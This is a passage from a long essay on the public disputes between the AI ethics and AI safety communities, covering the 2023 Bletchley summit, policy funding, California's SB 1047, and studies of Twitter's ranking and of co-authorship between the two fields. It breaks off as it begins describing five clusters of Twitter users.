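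Ministers thought national governments and existing bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe could deal with discrimination, misinformation and job losses caused by AI. This division of labour was defensible, since loss of control had no comparable forum. But it also meant that heads of government would discuss the safety advocates' concerns in person and leave most of the ethics researchers' concerns to officials.

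The 16 October programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) was a little broader. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered bias along with election disruption, crime, online safety and global inequality.

Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, announced on X that only about 100 people would attend, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He cited the small venue and the need for a focused discussion. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees nevertheless included both AI ethics and AI safety groups. The ethics groups included the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The safety groups included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute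 and Open Philanthropy. The list contained 46 universities, research bodies and civil-society groups, but no trade union.

### "A missed opportunity"

About a week before the summit, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other academics published a letter warning that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, as The Next Web reported in *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics* (2023). On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained to Sunak that the summit was already too focused on such warnings.

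The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign Connected by Data organised the second letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and AI Now among the signatories. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on "remote" existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. Their own examples were people fired by an algorithm, profiled by lenders based on postcode, or placed under biometric surveillance.

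AI Now and Mozilla were invited to the summit, so it did not exclude every critic. The unions had a stronger complaint, because software was already helping employers decide whom to hire and fire, and no union was there to speak for the people affected. In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories told Sunak that solving present problems would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

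Some of the critics who did attend issued a statement. AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* carries the names of the Algorithmic Justice League and the researcher Deborah Raji. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing at every stage of a system's development instead of letting companies assess their own systems, and make someone legally liable when things go wrong. A safety advocate could support nearly all of this, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also put its name to the statement.

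### Harris and the word "existential"

On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. According to the transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, calling these threats profound and saying they demanded global action. She then turned to people AI was already hurting. When an old man is removed from his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

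Harris asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She proposed that AI safety cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to those to individuals.

Meredith Whittaker had used "existential" in much the same way in May, when she objected to Hinton's remark about Timnit Gebru. Harris did not say where she got the idea, and it may not have come from Whittaker. Her questions are effective because they make the listener think about a particular person. They are less helpful for setting priorities, because a court can release and compensate a wrongly imprisoned man, while extinction has no remedy. But Harris was not asking anyone to choose, and in the same speech she announced both an American AI Safety Institute, which would test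 models, and steps towards rules for the government's own use of AI.

Both meanings of "existential" also appeared in the summit's roundtables, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group on loss of control concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", but that nobody could yet rule out such a risk from later models. The group on AI in society, chaired by the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake, who also signed the critics' statement, concluded that known frontier models posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The conclusions are compatible because Schaake's group used "existential" in its broader sense.

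The group on loss of control also thought that pausing some frontier development might be suitable, seven months after critics had ridiculed the pause letter on Twitter. Britain published the summaries in its role as summit chair, and they were not government policy. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, 28 governments according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, agreed to work together on the risks but did not commit to a pause.

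### Who paid the policy staff

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's work on AI regulation, and his three main allies on it each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico they feared this network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

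The complaint was already common in AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues write that one of the ethics camp's grievances is the safety community's success at getting sympathetic people into influential positions.

The arrangement that Lazzaro described as covert influence was legal, and Open Philanthropy's grants database names all 15 fellows of the 2022 cohort and where they worked. Their programme cost $2,869,940. By comparison, Lazzaro reports that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. The sums are not quite equivalent, since fellows in government offices had access that lobbyists have to request. Not every fellow worked on AI or for the government. Several were at biosecurity organisations, and one was at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which later signed the critics' statement at Bletchley.

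The main reply came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped launch and that now ran the fellowships. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start, that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Some fellows worked on present harms, for instance by auditing AI tools for equity.

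This answers the charge that donors instructed the fellows, but it does not fully answer the worry about priorities, because a funder can influence policy just by choosing which gaps in Congress's expertise to fill. A senator who gets a free specialist in AI and biotechnology, but none in housing discrimination, will probably hear more about AI and biotechnology.

Politico later reported on RAND, a research organisation that advises the government. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarised Politico's findings that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and that its researchers had strongly influenced the requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy credited its grantees with contributing to the order and to the Bletchley summit. It evidently thought its money had made a difference, although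 the grantees may have been acting on views they already held. Despite their influence, the order still addressed present harms.

People outside both movements disagreed about how much this mattered. In VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said that officials had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived and that nobody was duping them. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, echoed the distraction claim. He thought that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance".

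### OpenAI's board and the accelerationists

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Both had ties to effective altruism, and VentureBeat reported that all the directors who did not work for the company had such ties.

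Many people on Twitter concluded, on thin evidence, that effective altruists had tried to wreck OpenAI out of fear of AI. The board's stated complaint was about honesty, and the law firm that later reviewed the decision for OpenAI found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The belief still badly damaged effective altruism's reputation, a year after FTX collapsed. Under either explanation, the outcome was bad for AI safety advocates who had trusted a non-profit board to restrain a powerful lab, because the board had used its power and lost.

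The accelerationists, or e/acc, gained most from the episode. Their movement had grown on Twitter during 2023, partly through Guillaume Verdon's posts under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. A month before Altman's dismissal, Marc Andreessen had published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed existential risk as an enemy idea, along with tech ethics, social responsibility, and trust and safety (the industry's name for work against abuse on platforms).

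Andreessen's list shows how the sides had changed. Gebru and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about nearly everything, but both want outside limits on what companies can build. Accelerationists see compulsory bias audits and limits on training runs as ways of slowing AI development. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, called the argument between effective altruism and e/acc a "distraction" for AI policy, the same word ethics researchers had used for talk of extinction.

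Some politicians attacked both sets of concerns at once, objecting to work against misinformation as well as work on catastrophic risk. A letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, accused RAND of close ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, and pointed out that Biden's order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. It also accused RAND of helping the administration to "censor Americans' online speech".

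In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, also criticized Open Philanthropy, accusing it of financing a global campaign of fear. According to Fortune (2025), he cited as evidence a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both the risks and the benefits. Politico's sources had worried that its money would delay rules for technology companies, whereas Sacks wanted fewer such rules.

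### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first big test of which camps would side with each other. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

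Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Andreessen's investment firm, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. The opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI fits poorly with the theory that big companies wanted such rules to keep out competitors. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Groups concerned with AI ethics had no common position on the bill. The youth organisation Encode Justice sponsored it with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and a third group. Sneha Revanur had founded Encode Justice in 2020 to fight a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, so its roots were in AI ethics. Mozilla and Hugging Face, however, joined the open-source research group EleutherAI in warning legislators about the bill's effect on open-source AI. A developer who lets anyone download a model cannot control how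 people later use it, so a duty to prevent catastrophes could discourage such releases.

Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni worked at Hugging Face, but their employer's letter does not show what either of them thought. It is also unclear where Gebru, Emily Bender, Whittaker, Joy Buolamwini and Raji stood on SB 1047, even given their other opinions. Raji, for example, had called at Bletchley for independent testing and legal liability, and the bill contained a version of each. But its main duties concerned catastrophes caused by a few very large models, and would not have helped someone rejected by a hiring tool. Someone with Raji's stated aims could have supported the bill as a first step or dismissed it as a law about the wrong systems.

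The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of where people used them, so a smaller model making critical decisions would escape regulation. The critics at Bletchley had used a similar argument to call for more regulation, saying that governments should examine AI systems in the contexts where people use them.

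AB 2930, a bill that would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for algorithmic discrimination, failed in the same session. The timing fits the claim that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms, but business groups had lobbied against AB 2930 specifically, and the same legislature passed several laws on deepfakes.

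## How Twitter's design affected the quarrels

By 2024 the two communities were competing for the attention of governors and prime ministers, but most of their earlier clashes had started on Twitter or reached a wide audience there.

| Clash | Trigger | First reply on record | Form of the exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru's exit from Google, December 2020 | Google's order to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots" | Jeff Dean's email to his staff | Tweets against company emails | Thousands signed a petition, and FAccT dropped Google as a sponsor |
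| Thread on longtermism, January 2022 | A conversation about comparing machines with disabled people | An effective altruist's tweet accepting part of the criticism | Twitter thread, then debate on the Effective Altruism Forum | Forum users disagreed about how to respond |
| TESCREAL, from March 2023 | Torres's thread | Essay by Hughes and Sennesh, one of the earliest critiques | Threads, profiles and essays | The word reached newspapers long before the paper appeared |
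| Pause letter, March 2023 | The letter and its first footnote | Bender's thread | Thread, brief exchange with Brakel, then statements from both sides | No lab paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The one-sentence statement | Bender's tweet the same day | Single tweets, then press articles | The charges of marketing and distraction spread |

Only the effective altruist in January 2022 spoke directly to the person who had started the argument. Dean wrote to his own staff, Hughes and Sennesh wrote for readers of essays, and Bender addressed her own followers both times. Twitter made it unusually easy to argue in front of friends, though people did so long before it existed.

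### Answering an opponent before one's own followers

Bender's thread on the pause letter paired screenshots with her comments, much like a series of quote tweets. Many of her followers may have first read the institute's words alongside her response. When Mark Brakel replied for the institute, he was arguing in front of Bender's followers.

*To Reply or to Quote* (Zade, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared whom replies and quote tweets address. The study examined 340 responses to tweets about Robert Mueller's July 2019 testimony to Congress on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Half were replies and half were quote tweets, and political opponents of the original author wrote half of each. Of the replies, 73.5 percent spoke to the original author, compared with 43.3 percent of the quote tweets. The rest of the quote tweets broadcast the message to a different audience.

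In January 2023 Hilda Bastian, in *Quote Tweeting*, reviewed 37 studies and found conflicting results on whether quote tweets make Twitter less civil, with no sign of a large effect either way. Most of the abuse seemed to be in replies and hashtags. The rate of disagreement varied by topic, with 25 percent in quote tweets about Covid vaccines and 58 percent in quote tweets of American politicians in 2015. Zade and colleagues found that people who quoted a tweet they opposed were more likely to include evidence than people who quoted one they supported.

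However, none of the studies could measure pile-ons, in which a crowd of strangers turns on one person. Many people fear this effect of quote tweets most. Bastian also found no research on sharing screenshots of tweets, the practice closest to Bender's.

Before the 2020 American election, Twitter prompted users to add a comment whenever they reposted something, hoping that quoting would make people more thoughtful. Reposting fell by 20 percent overall, but 45 percent of the additional quote tweets consisted of a single word, and Twitter dropped the prompt.

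On this evidence, quote tweets probably changed who saw an argument more than how rude it was. This still mattered in the dispute over the pause letter, because Bender accepted the proposals for watermarks, transparency and liability in separate tweets of one thread. Someone who saw only a friend's repost of her tweet on "digital minds" would not have known that she and the institute wanted several of the same rules.

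### One tweet, several audiences

Gebru's January 2022 thread followed a conversation among people who largely agreed with one another and needed no explanation of her anger. Effective altruists read the same tweets as an attack on their movement. The effective altruist who answered Gebru therefore had to write a reply that she might accept and other effective altruists would not resent. Some did resent it because they thought it conceded too much.

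Twitter's private messages let people talk without having to satisfy a second audience. According to CNN's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*, Gebru privately messaged Bender on Twitter in September 2020 to ask whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. The two later wrote "Stochastic Parrots" together, so Twitter helped produce both the paper and the fights over it.

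*User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022), a study of more than 85,300 randomly sampled Twitter conversations, found that among conversations with at least one toxic tweet, those with more participants were more toxic. These conversations also tended to follow the tone of the first reply to a toxic tweet. The January 2022 quarrel fits this pattern, since the first known reply was conciliatory and much of the later argument took place on a calmer forum. But a subject that makes people angry can produce both a nasty first reply and a nasty conversation, so the study cannot show that a polite reply could have calmed the other participants.

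*Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) found that Twitter users tended to engage with people like themselves, but that toxic tweets became more frequent as users dealt more with people of different political views. Other factors also mattered, including a user's past behavior. These findings complicate the common explanation that people are hostile online because they hear only from their own side. If the AI communities followed the same pattern, some of the hostility came from contact rather than isolation. The two communities had seldom interacted in depth anywhere else, and for many members a hostile tweet may have been the first thing they read by someone on the other side.

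### Ranking and attacks on the other side

In a tweet about "AI bros" on the day of the extinction statement, Bender named an opposing group and accused it of bad faith, which gave both sides a reason to react.

Twitter had used machine learning to order the home feed since 2016, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). By April 2023 the software estimated how likely each user was to engage with a tweet in ten ways, including reposting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. A supporter who reposted Bender's tweet and an AI safety advocate who replied angrily could therefore both have helped it reach more people. A tweet saying that bias and extinction both deserve research money gives people much less to react to. It is unknown how far the ranking spread Bender's tweet, and the research on this mechanism is mostly about posts on American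 politics.

Some of the reward comes from users rather than software. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. On gun control and climate change, this association was stronger among people who shared the author's politics than among opponents. Attempts to replicate the main result have had mixed success.

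Mentioning the opposing side seems to increase sharing more than emotional language does. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) studied 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the other political side raised the odds of a post being shared by 67 percent on average, an effect nearly five times as strong as that of negative language. On Twitter, the increase ranged from 29 percent for conservative news outlets to 180 percent for Republican members of Congress. These results may not carry over to the AI quarrels, because the accounts had large partisan followings and the words counted were mostly politicians' names and terms like "left-wing", not "AI bro" or "doomer".

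Neither study separates what people chose to share from what the software showed them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues separated the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a study of 806 American Twitter users conducted in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two sets mixed together.

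Milli and colleagues reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary from tweet to tweet. By a common convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about their opponents (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers rated the political tweets the software chose below those from the chronological feed, although they slightly preferred the software's choices overall.

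This study is the best evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured hostile tweets at about the time of the AI quarrels. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only a few days of their feeds. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which does AI safety research, paid for it, though the result does not seem to favour either AI community.

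Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted to see. It contained less hostility, but nearly all the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side, and the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers who dislike online anger may still enjoy it when it is aimed at the other side, and changing the software would not remove that preference.

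*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern after the main clashes. In November 2024 the team ran 1,120 X accounts controlled by AI agents, each with an invented age, location and political outlook. The ranked feed showed these accounts more toxic and polarising posts than the feed of accounts they followed.

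An older experiment had more mixed results. According to *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), Jack Bandy and Tomo Lazovich found that abusive tweets made up a smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, but people with the ranked feed saw more abusive tweets in total. Both can be true if ranking keeps people reading for longer.

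### Did the feed change what people felt?

Seeing angrier tweets does not necessarily make people more hostile. In three experiments, researchers changed what people saw on X and then asked how warmly they felt towards the other American party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) paid people to use either the ranked or the chronological feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tried five new rankings, most designed to reduce hostility, on X, Facebook and Reddit at once.

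| Experiment | Participants | Length of the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down | 727, in 2024 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved up | 529, in 2024 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranked or chronological feed | 4,965, in 2023 | About 7 weeks | No detectable change in dislike of the other party |
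| Stray and colleagues: five new rankings | 9,386, in 2024–25 | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties about 1.5 degrees smaller |

These effects are small. They are compatible with one another because Gauthier and colleagues switched the whole ranking on or off, while the other two teams targeted particular kinds of post. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored the chronological feed, found no effect on polarisation.

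Piccardi and colleagues also found that moving hostile posts up made people angrier while they were reading, by about five points out of 100, but the increase did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Someone who opened Twitter during the week of the pause letter may well have been angry for an afternoon without thinking any worse of the other community a month later.

In an exploratory analysis from the same experiment, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that held for AI, the ranking software would have promoted tweets from the quarrel over technical news without especially favouring the rudest ones.

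The most lasting effect may be on whom people follow. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues moved some people from the chronological to the ranked feed. The share following at least one conservative account was 3.7 percentage points higher among them than among those who stayed on the chronological feed. People kept following such accounts after turning the ranking off. A newcomer who discovered AI through that summer's arguments could likewise have followed the people arguing and kept following them, though the experiment did not look at AI accounts.

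Applying any of this to AI ethics and AI safety takes some guesswork. Many people have identified as Democrats or Republicans all their lives, whereas most readers of Bender's tweets probably had no settled loyalty in the AI dispute, which should weaken the effects. On the other hand, the AI communities were small, and a few prominent accounts could reach a large part of both.

### Labels that sort people quickly

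Rathje's result depends on people having a word for the other side, and people arguing about AI acquired several in 2023. Torres's thread in March supplied "TESCREAL", which fitted easily into a tweet. Readers could take from it which people belonged together and that their beliefs were suspect, without first studying the seven ideologies it covers. Objecting that effective altruists and accelerationists want opposite policies took much more space.

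Jon Stokes, a technology writer, described this sorting as it happened in his newsletter post *AI Safety* (2023), which he rewrote when the pause letter came out. He thought people new to the issue began by trying to work out which side was "correct", often while still learning what it was about, and that AI confused them because it did not match the usual political divisions. That day, for example, he had seen a "gender critical" scholar side with the AI critic Gary Marcus on the letter, while Stokes, who calls himself anti-woke, cheered on a far-left account on the other side.

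Stokes, who described himself as an accelerationist, was not a neutral observer. His post sorted people into camps with names such as "language police", "x-riskers" and "intelligence deniers". He accused the last group of rejecting machine intelligence because they think the idea of intelligence is racist. That is a poor account of "Stochastic Parrots", whose argument is about whether a program can learn meaning from text. On 30 March he added a correction, accepting that many "x-riskers" consider doom possible rather than certain. A newsletter post can include such a correction, but a label repeated on Twitter appears without it.

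The labels meant different things to different writers. Stokes used "boomers" for people who forced AI into old political quarrels, while Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics* uses "AI boomers" for techno-optimists who want faster development, as opposed to "doomers".

### The pause letter in Twitter data

In *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) offer a rare measurement of tweets from one of the clashes. They collected tweets from 15 March to 12 April 2023, two weeks either side of the day the pause letter made the news, and built a network of 1,323 accounts from replies, retweets and mentions.

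Jess and Bayhan first counted tweets containing "risk", "danger" or "harm", which they considered the letter's most prominent words. The number jumped on 28 March and was back to normal the next day. They attribute much of the jump to retweets of a few influential accounts, although they also describe the words as dispersed across the network. They report no second rise around 31 March, when Gebru, Bender and their co-authors published their reply.

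They then used two programs to score each tweet's emotional tone from −1 to 1. The daily average stayed slightly positive, ranging from 0.02 to 0.18 on one and from 0.05 to 0.15 on the other. They concluded that the letter had very little influence on sentiment.

Average sentiment can stay flat while people become more divided, because positive tweets cancel out negative ones. The scores were also unreliable for individual tweets. One program rated a tweet about Italy's ban on ChatGPT as neutral (0.05), while the other rated it as strongly negative (−0.68).

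The sample is a bigger problem. Jess and Bayhan searched for tweets that mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI together with terms such as "LLM", so they would have missed a tweet that attacked longtermists or "AI hype" without those words. They did not sort accounts into AI ethics and AI safety. They also left out quote tweets, because the comment above a quoted tweet can change its meaning. Their study shows how briefly the letter's vocabulary held the attention of people discussing ChatGPT, but it provides little evidence about the quarrel between the two communities.

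### Mastodon and Bluesky

Some ethics researchers began to move elsewhere before the largest clashes. Bender joined the Mastodon server of Gebru's institute on 4 November 2022, according to her profile there, about a week after Elon Musk took over Twitter. Mastodon is a network of independently run servers, with no central company ranking the posts. Bender also kept using Twitter, where she wrote her threads on the pause letter the following spring. In March 2025 Gebru tweeted that she was considering leaving for Mastodon and Bluesky, according to Blockchain News' *Timnit Gebru Expresses Desire to Transition from Twitter to Alternative Platforms* (2025), a brief item for investors.

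When Bender joined, Mastodon had no quote button. Its lead developer had firmly ruled one out and did not say he was open to the idea until January 2023. The worry was "dunking", or mocking an opponent to amuse one's followers. The software developer Manton Reece (2025) agreed that dunking was real but doubted that quote posts were "make or break", given everything else wrong with social media.

The move to Mastodon offers a possible test of Twitter's influence. If ranking and quote tweets made people harsher, the same researchers should have written more mildly on Mastodon. But they also had fewer opponents there, so a milder tone could mean that nobody was provoking them. Bender continued her criticism on her podcast after leaving Twitter.

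### Had the groups already split?

The rival explanation is that the two communities would have fallen out anyway. They had different funders, conferences and political outlooks before any of these clashes, and members of each built careers on problems the other considered secondary. Bristow and colleagues write that the pause-letter exchange "brought broader attention to tensions" between the communities, which implies the tensions were already there.

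Much of the conflict did not depend on Twitter's design. Gebru and Google's managers fought in meetings and emails. Torres argued against longtermism in magazines, and effective altruists ranked AI ethics near the bottom on their own forum. Bender and her co-authors would have objected to the pause letter's footnote even if they had read it in print.

Bender answered the pause letter twice in one week, once in a mocking Twitter thread and once in a more formal joint statement with Gebru, Mitchell and McMillan-Major. Both accused the letter of hype and accepted some of the same measures. The statement was slightly softer in tone, but having three co-authors and time to edit may explain that as well as the change of format does.

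Twitter may still have affected the quarrels, even though the two communities were already divided. Communities can disagree for years without most of their members knowing or caring, but Twitter showed each one the other's harshest statements. The experiments make it plausible that Twitter's ranking of posts increased this exposure, but they are much weaker evidence that ranking changed people's lasting opinions.

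To tell whether Twitter hardened the split or only displayed it, researchers would need a record of what members of both communities wrote on Twitter and elsewhere, beginning before 2020 and including quote tweets. They could then compare heavy Twitter users with people who had similar jobs and funders but hardly used it. If Twitter hardened the split, the heavy users' papers, talks and forum posts should have become more hostile after the clashes, and changed more than the other group's. If Twitter only displayed the split, the two groups should have changed in much the same way.

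Studying how Twitter's design affected the quarrels has become harder. Jess and Bayhan collected their tweets through free academic access, which the company has since ended, so researchers now have to pay. Morosini and colleagues used artificial accounts partly because outsiders cannot inspect the ranking algorithm. Researchers can use such accounts to see what X recommends today, but not what it showed an AI researcher in March 2023.

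Even with a complete archive, it would be hard to tell whether Twitter made people combative or combative people simply liked Twitter more. Random assignment would solve this problem, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* reports that the company kept a randomly chosen group of nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. That was roughly 1% of users. If 5,000 people were active in the two AI communities, about 50 of them would have been in the group, which is enough to detect only a large effect.

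## How deep the division runs, and attempts to bridge it

Tweets from the clashes are hard to recover, but scientific papers remain archived under their authors' names. Researchers have used these papers to measure how separate AI ethics and AI safety are outside their public arguments.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology and responsible AI published between 2020 and 2025. They then examined who had written together on the 6,442 that were mainly about ethics or safety. In 83.1 percent of collaborations, both researchers belonged to the same field.

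Network researchers use "homophily" for the share of co-author pairs in which both people work in the same field. Suppose that, of ten pairs, five are both in safety, three are both in ethics, and two have one person from each field. Eight of the ten pairs stay within a field, so homophily is 80 percent. The figure for each field alone is lower because a mixed pair counts against both. It is five out of seven (71 percent) for safety and three out of five (60 percent) for ethics. The real figures have the same pattern, with 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. If two equally large groups chose co-authors at random, about half of all pairs would stay within a group.

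The deep division suggested by the 83.1 percent figure depends heavily on how Roytburg and Miller decided who belonged to each field. They listed 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, and labelled each paper by the terms it matched. "Explainability" was a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, though both can describe research on making automated decisions understandable. The lists also picked up many irrelevant papers. A language model then removed these, but the field of each remaining paper still depended on the terms it matched.

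The study labelled authors by their papers, including co-written ones, so two people who wrote all their papers together always share a label. This method produces some of the homophily, and neither of the study's statistical tests, which shuffle the labels or rewire the links, corrects for it.

The network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 27 percent matched only safety terms, 22 percent only ethics terms and 51 percent both. The published percentages are exactly consistent with there being just two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to the nearer side. In both cases, the headline figure doesn't show mixed authors as a separate category, though they are the largest one. A single stray keyword could make someone "mixed", so the data don't show that half of these researchers work in both fields, but the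 researchers don't fit easily into two camps either.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people hold the fields together. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 percent of the links between the fields to 5 percent of papers, but in their results a similar figure applies to authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration comes from a few people writing a great many papers, which would be true without any division.

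Their best evidence of a gap is that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when labels were assigned at random. The figure was 23.6 percent for two safety researchers but only 15.0 percent for two ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within reach of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. This suggests that AI ethics is loosely connected, which is unsurprising in a field that includes lawyers, sociologists and statisticians.

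### Mostly silence

Co-authorship shows who works together but not what they write about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. They had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores gave four categories:

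| Category | What the papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignore the other field or mention it in passing | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Connect the two sets of concerns without discussing the other field's positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the disagreements and look for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's view of the problem | 32 |

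Someone who knew the two communities only from Twitter would expect far more than 32 hostile papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from a difference in topic. A paper on fairness in lending, for example, may leave out rogue machines because they are irrelevant to its subject.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48 percent against 0.34 percent). This gives some support to the forum commenter who thought most of the hostility came from the ethics side, although there were only 26 such ethics papers and six such safety papers. "Confrontational" is also too harsh a label for some of these papers. One of the examples argues that fears of losing control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack, an objection that a safety researcher can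 answer with evidence. Safety papers referred to ethics more often than ethics papers referred to safety, but they seldom did more than mention it.

These classifications are approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first (0.48 and 0.38 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the later figures don't measure fully independent agreement.

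The papers that did engage with the other field often dealt with human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow people's preferences, while ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. Researchers in both fields also complain that tests of AI systems fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Sometimes one field's remedy creates a problem that the other field studies, and neither can solve it alone. For instance, filters that stop a model from producing toxic language can bias it against marginalised groups.

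### Five clusters on Twitter

A different picture comes from a project that sorted people by their tweets. Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, published their results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Brooks started from about 50 accounts that he considered good sources on AI and used data on who followed whom to find more, leaving out organisations and anyone with over 300,000 followers. He then had a language model summarise the views in some 400,000 tweets from about 740 people, all written after 1 March 2023, and grouped the summaries into five clusters:

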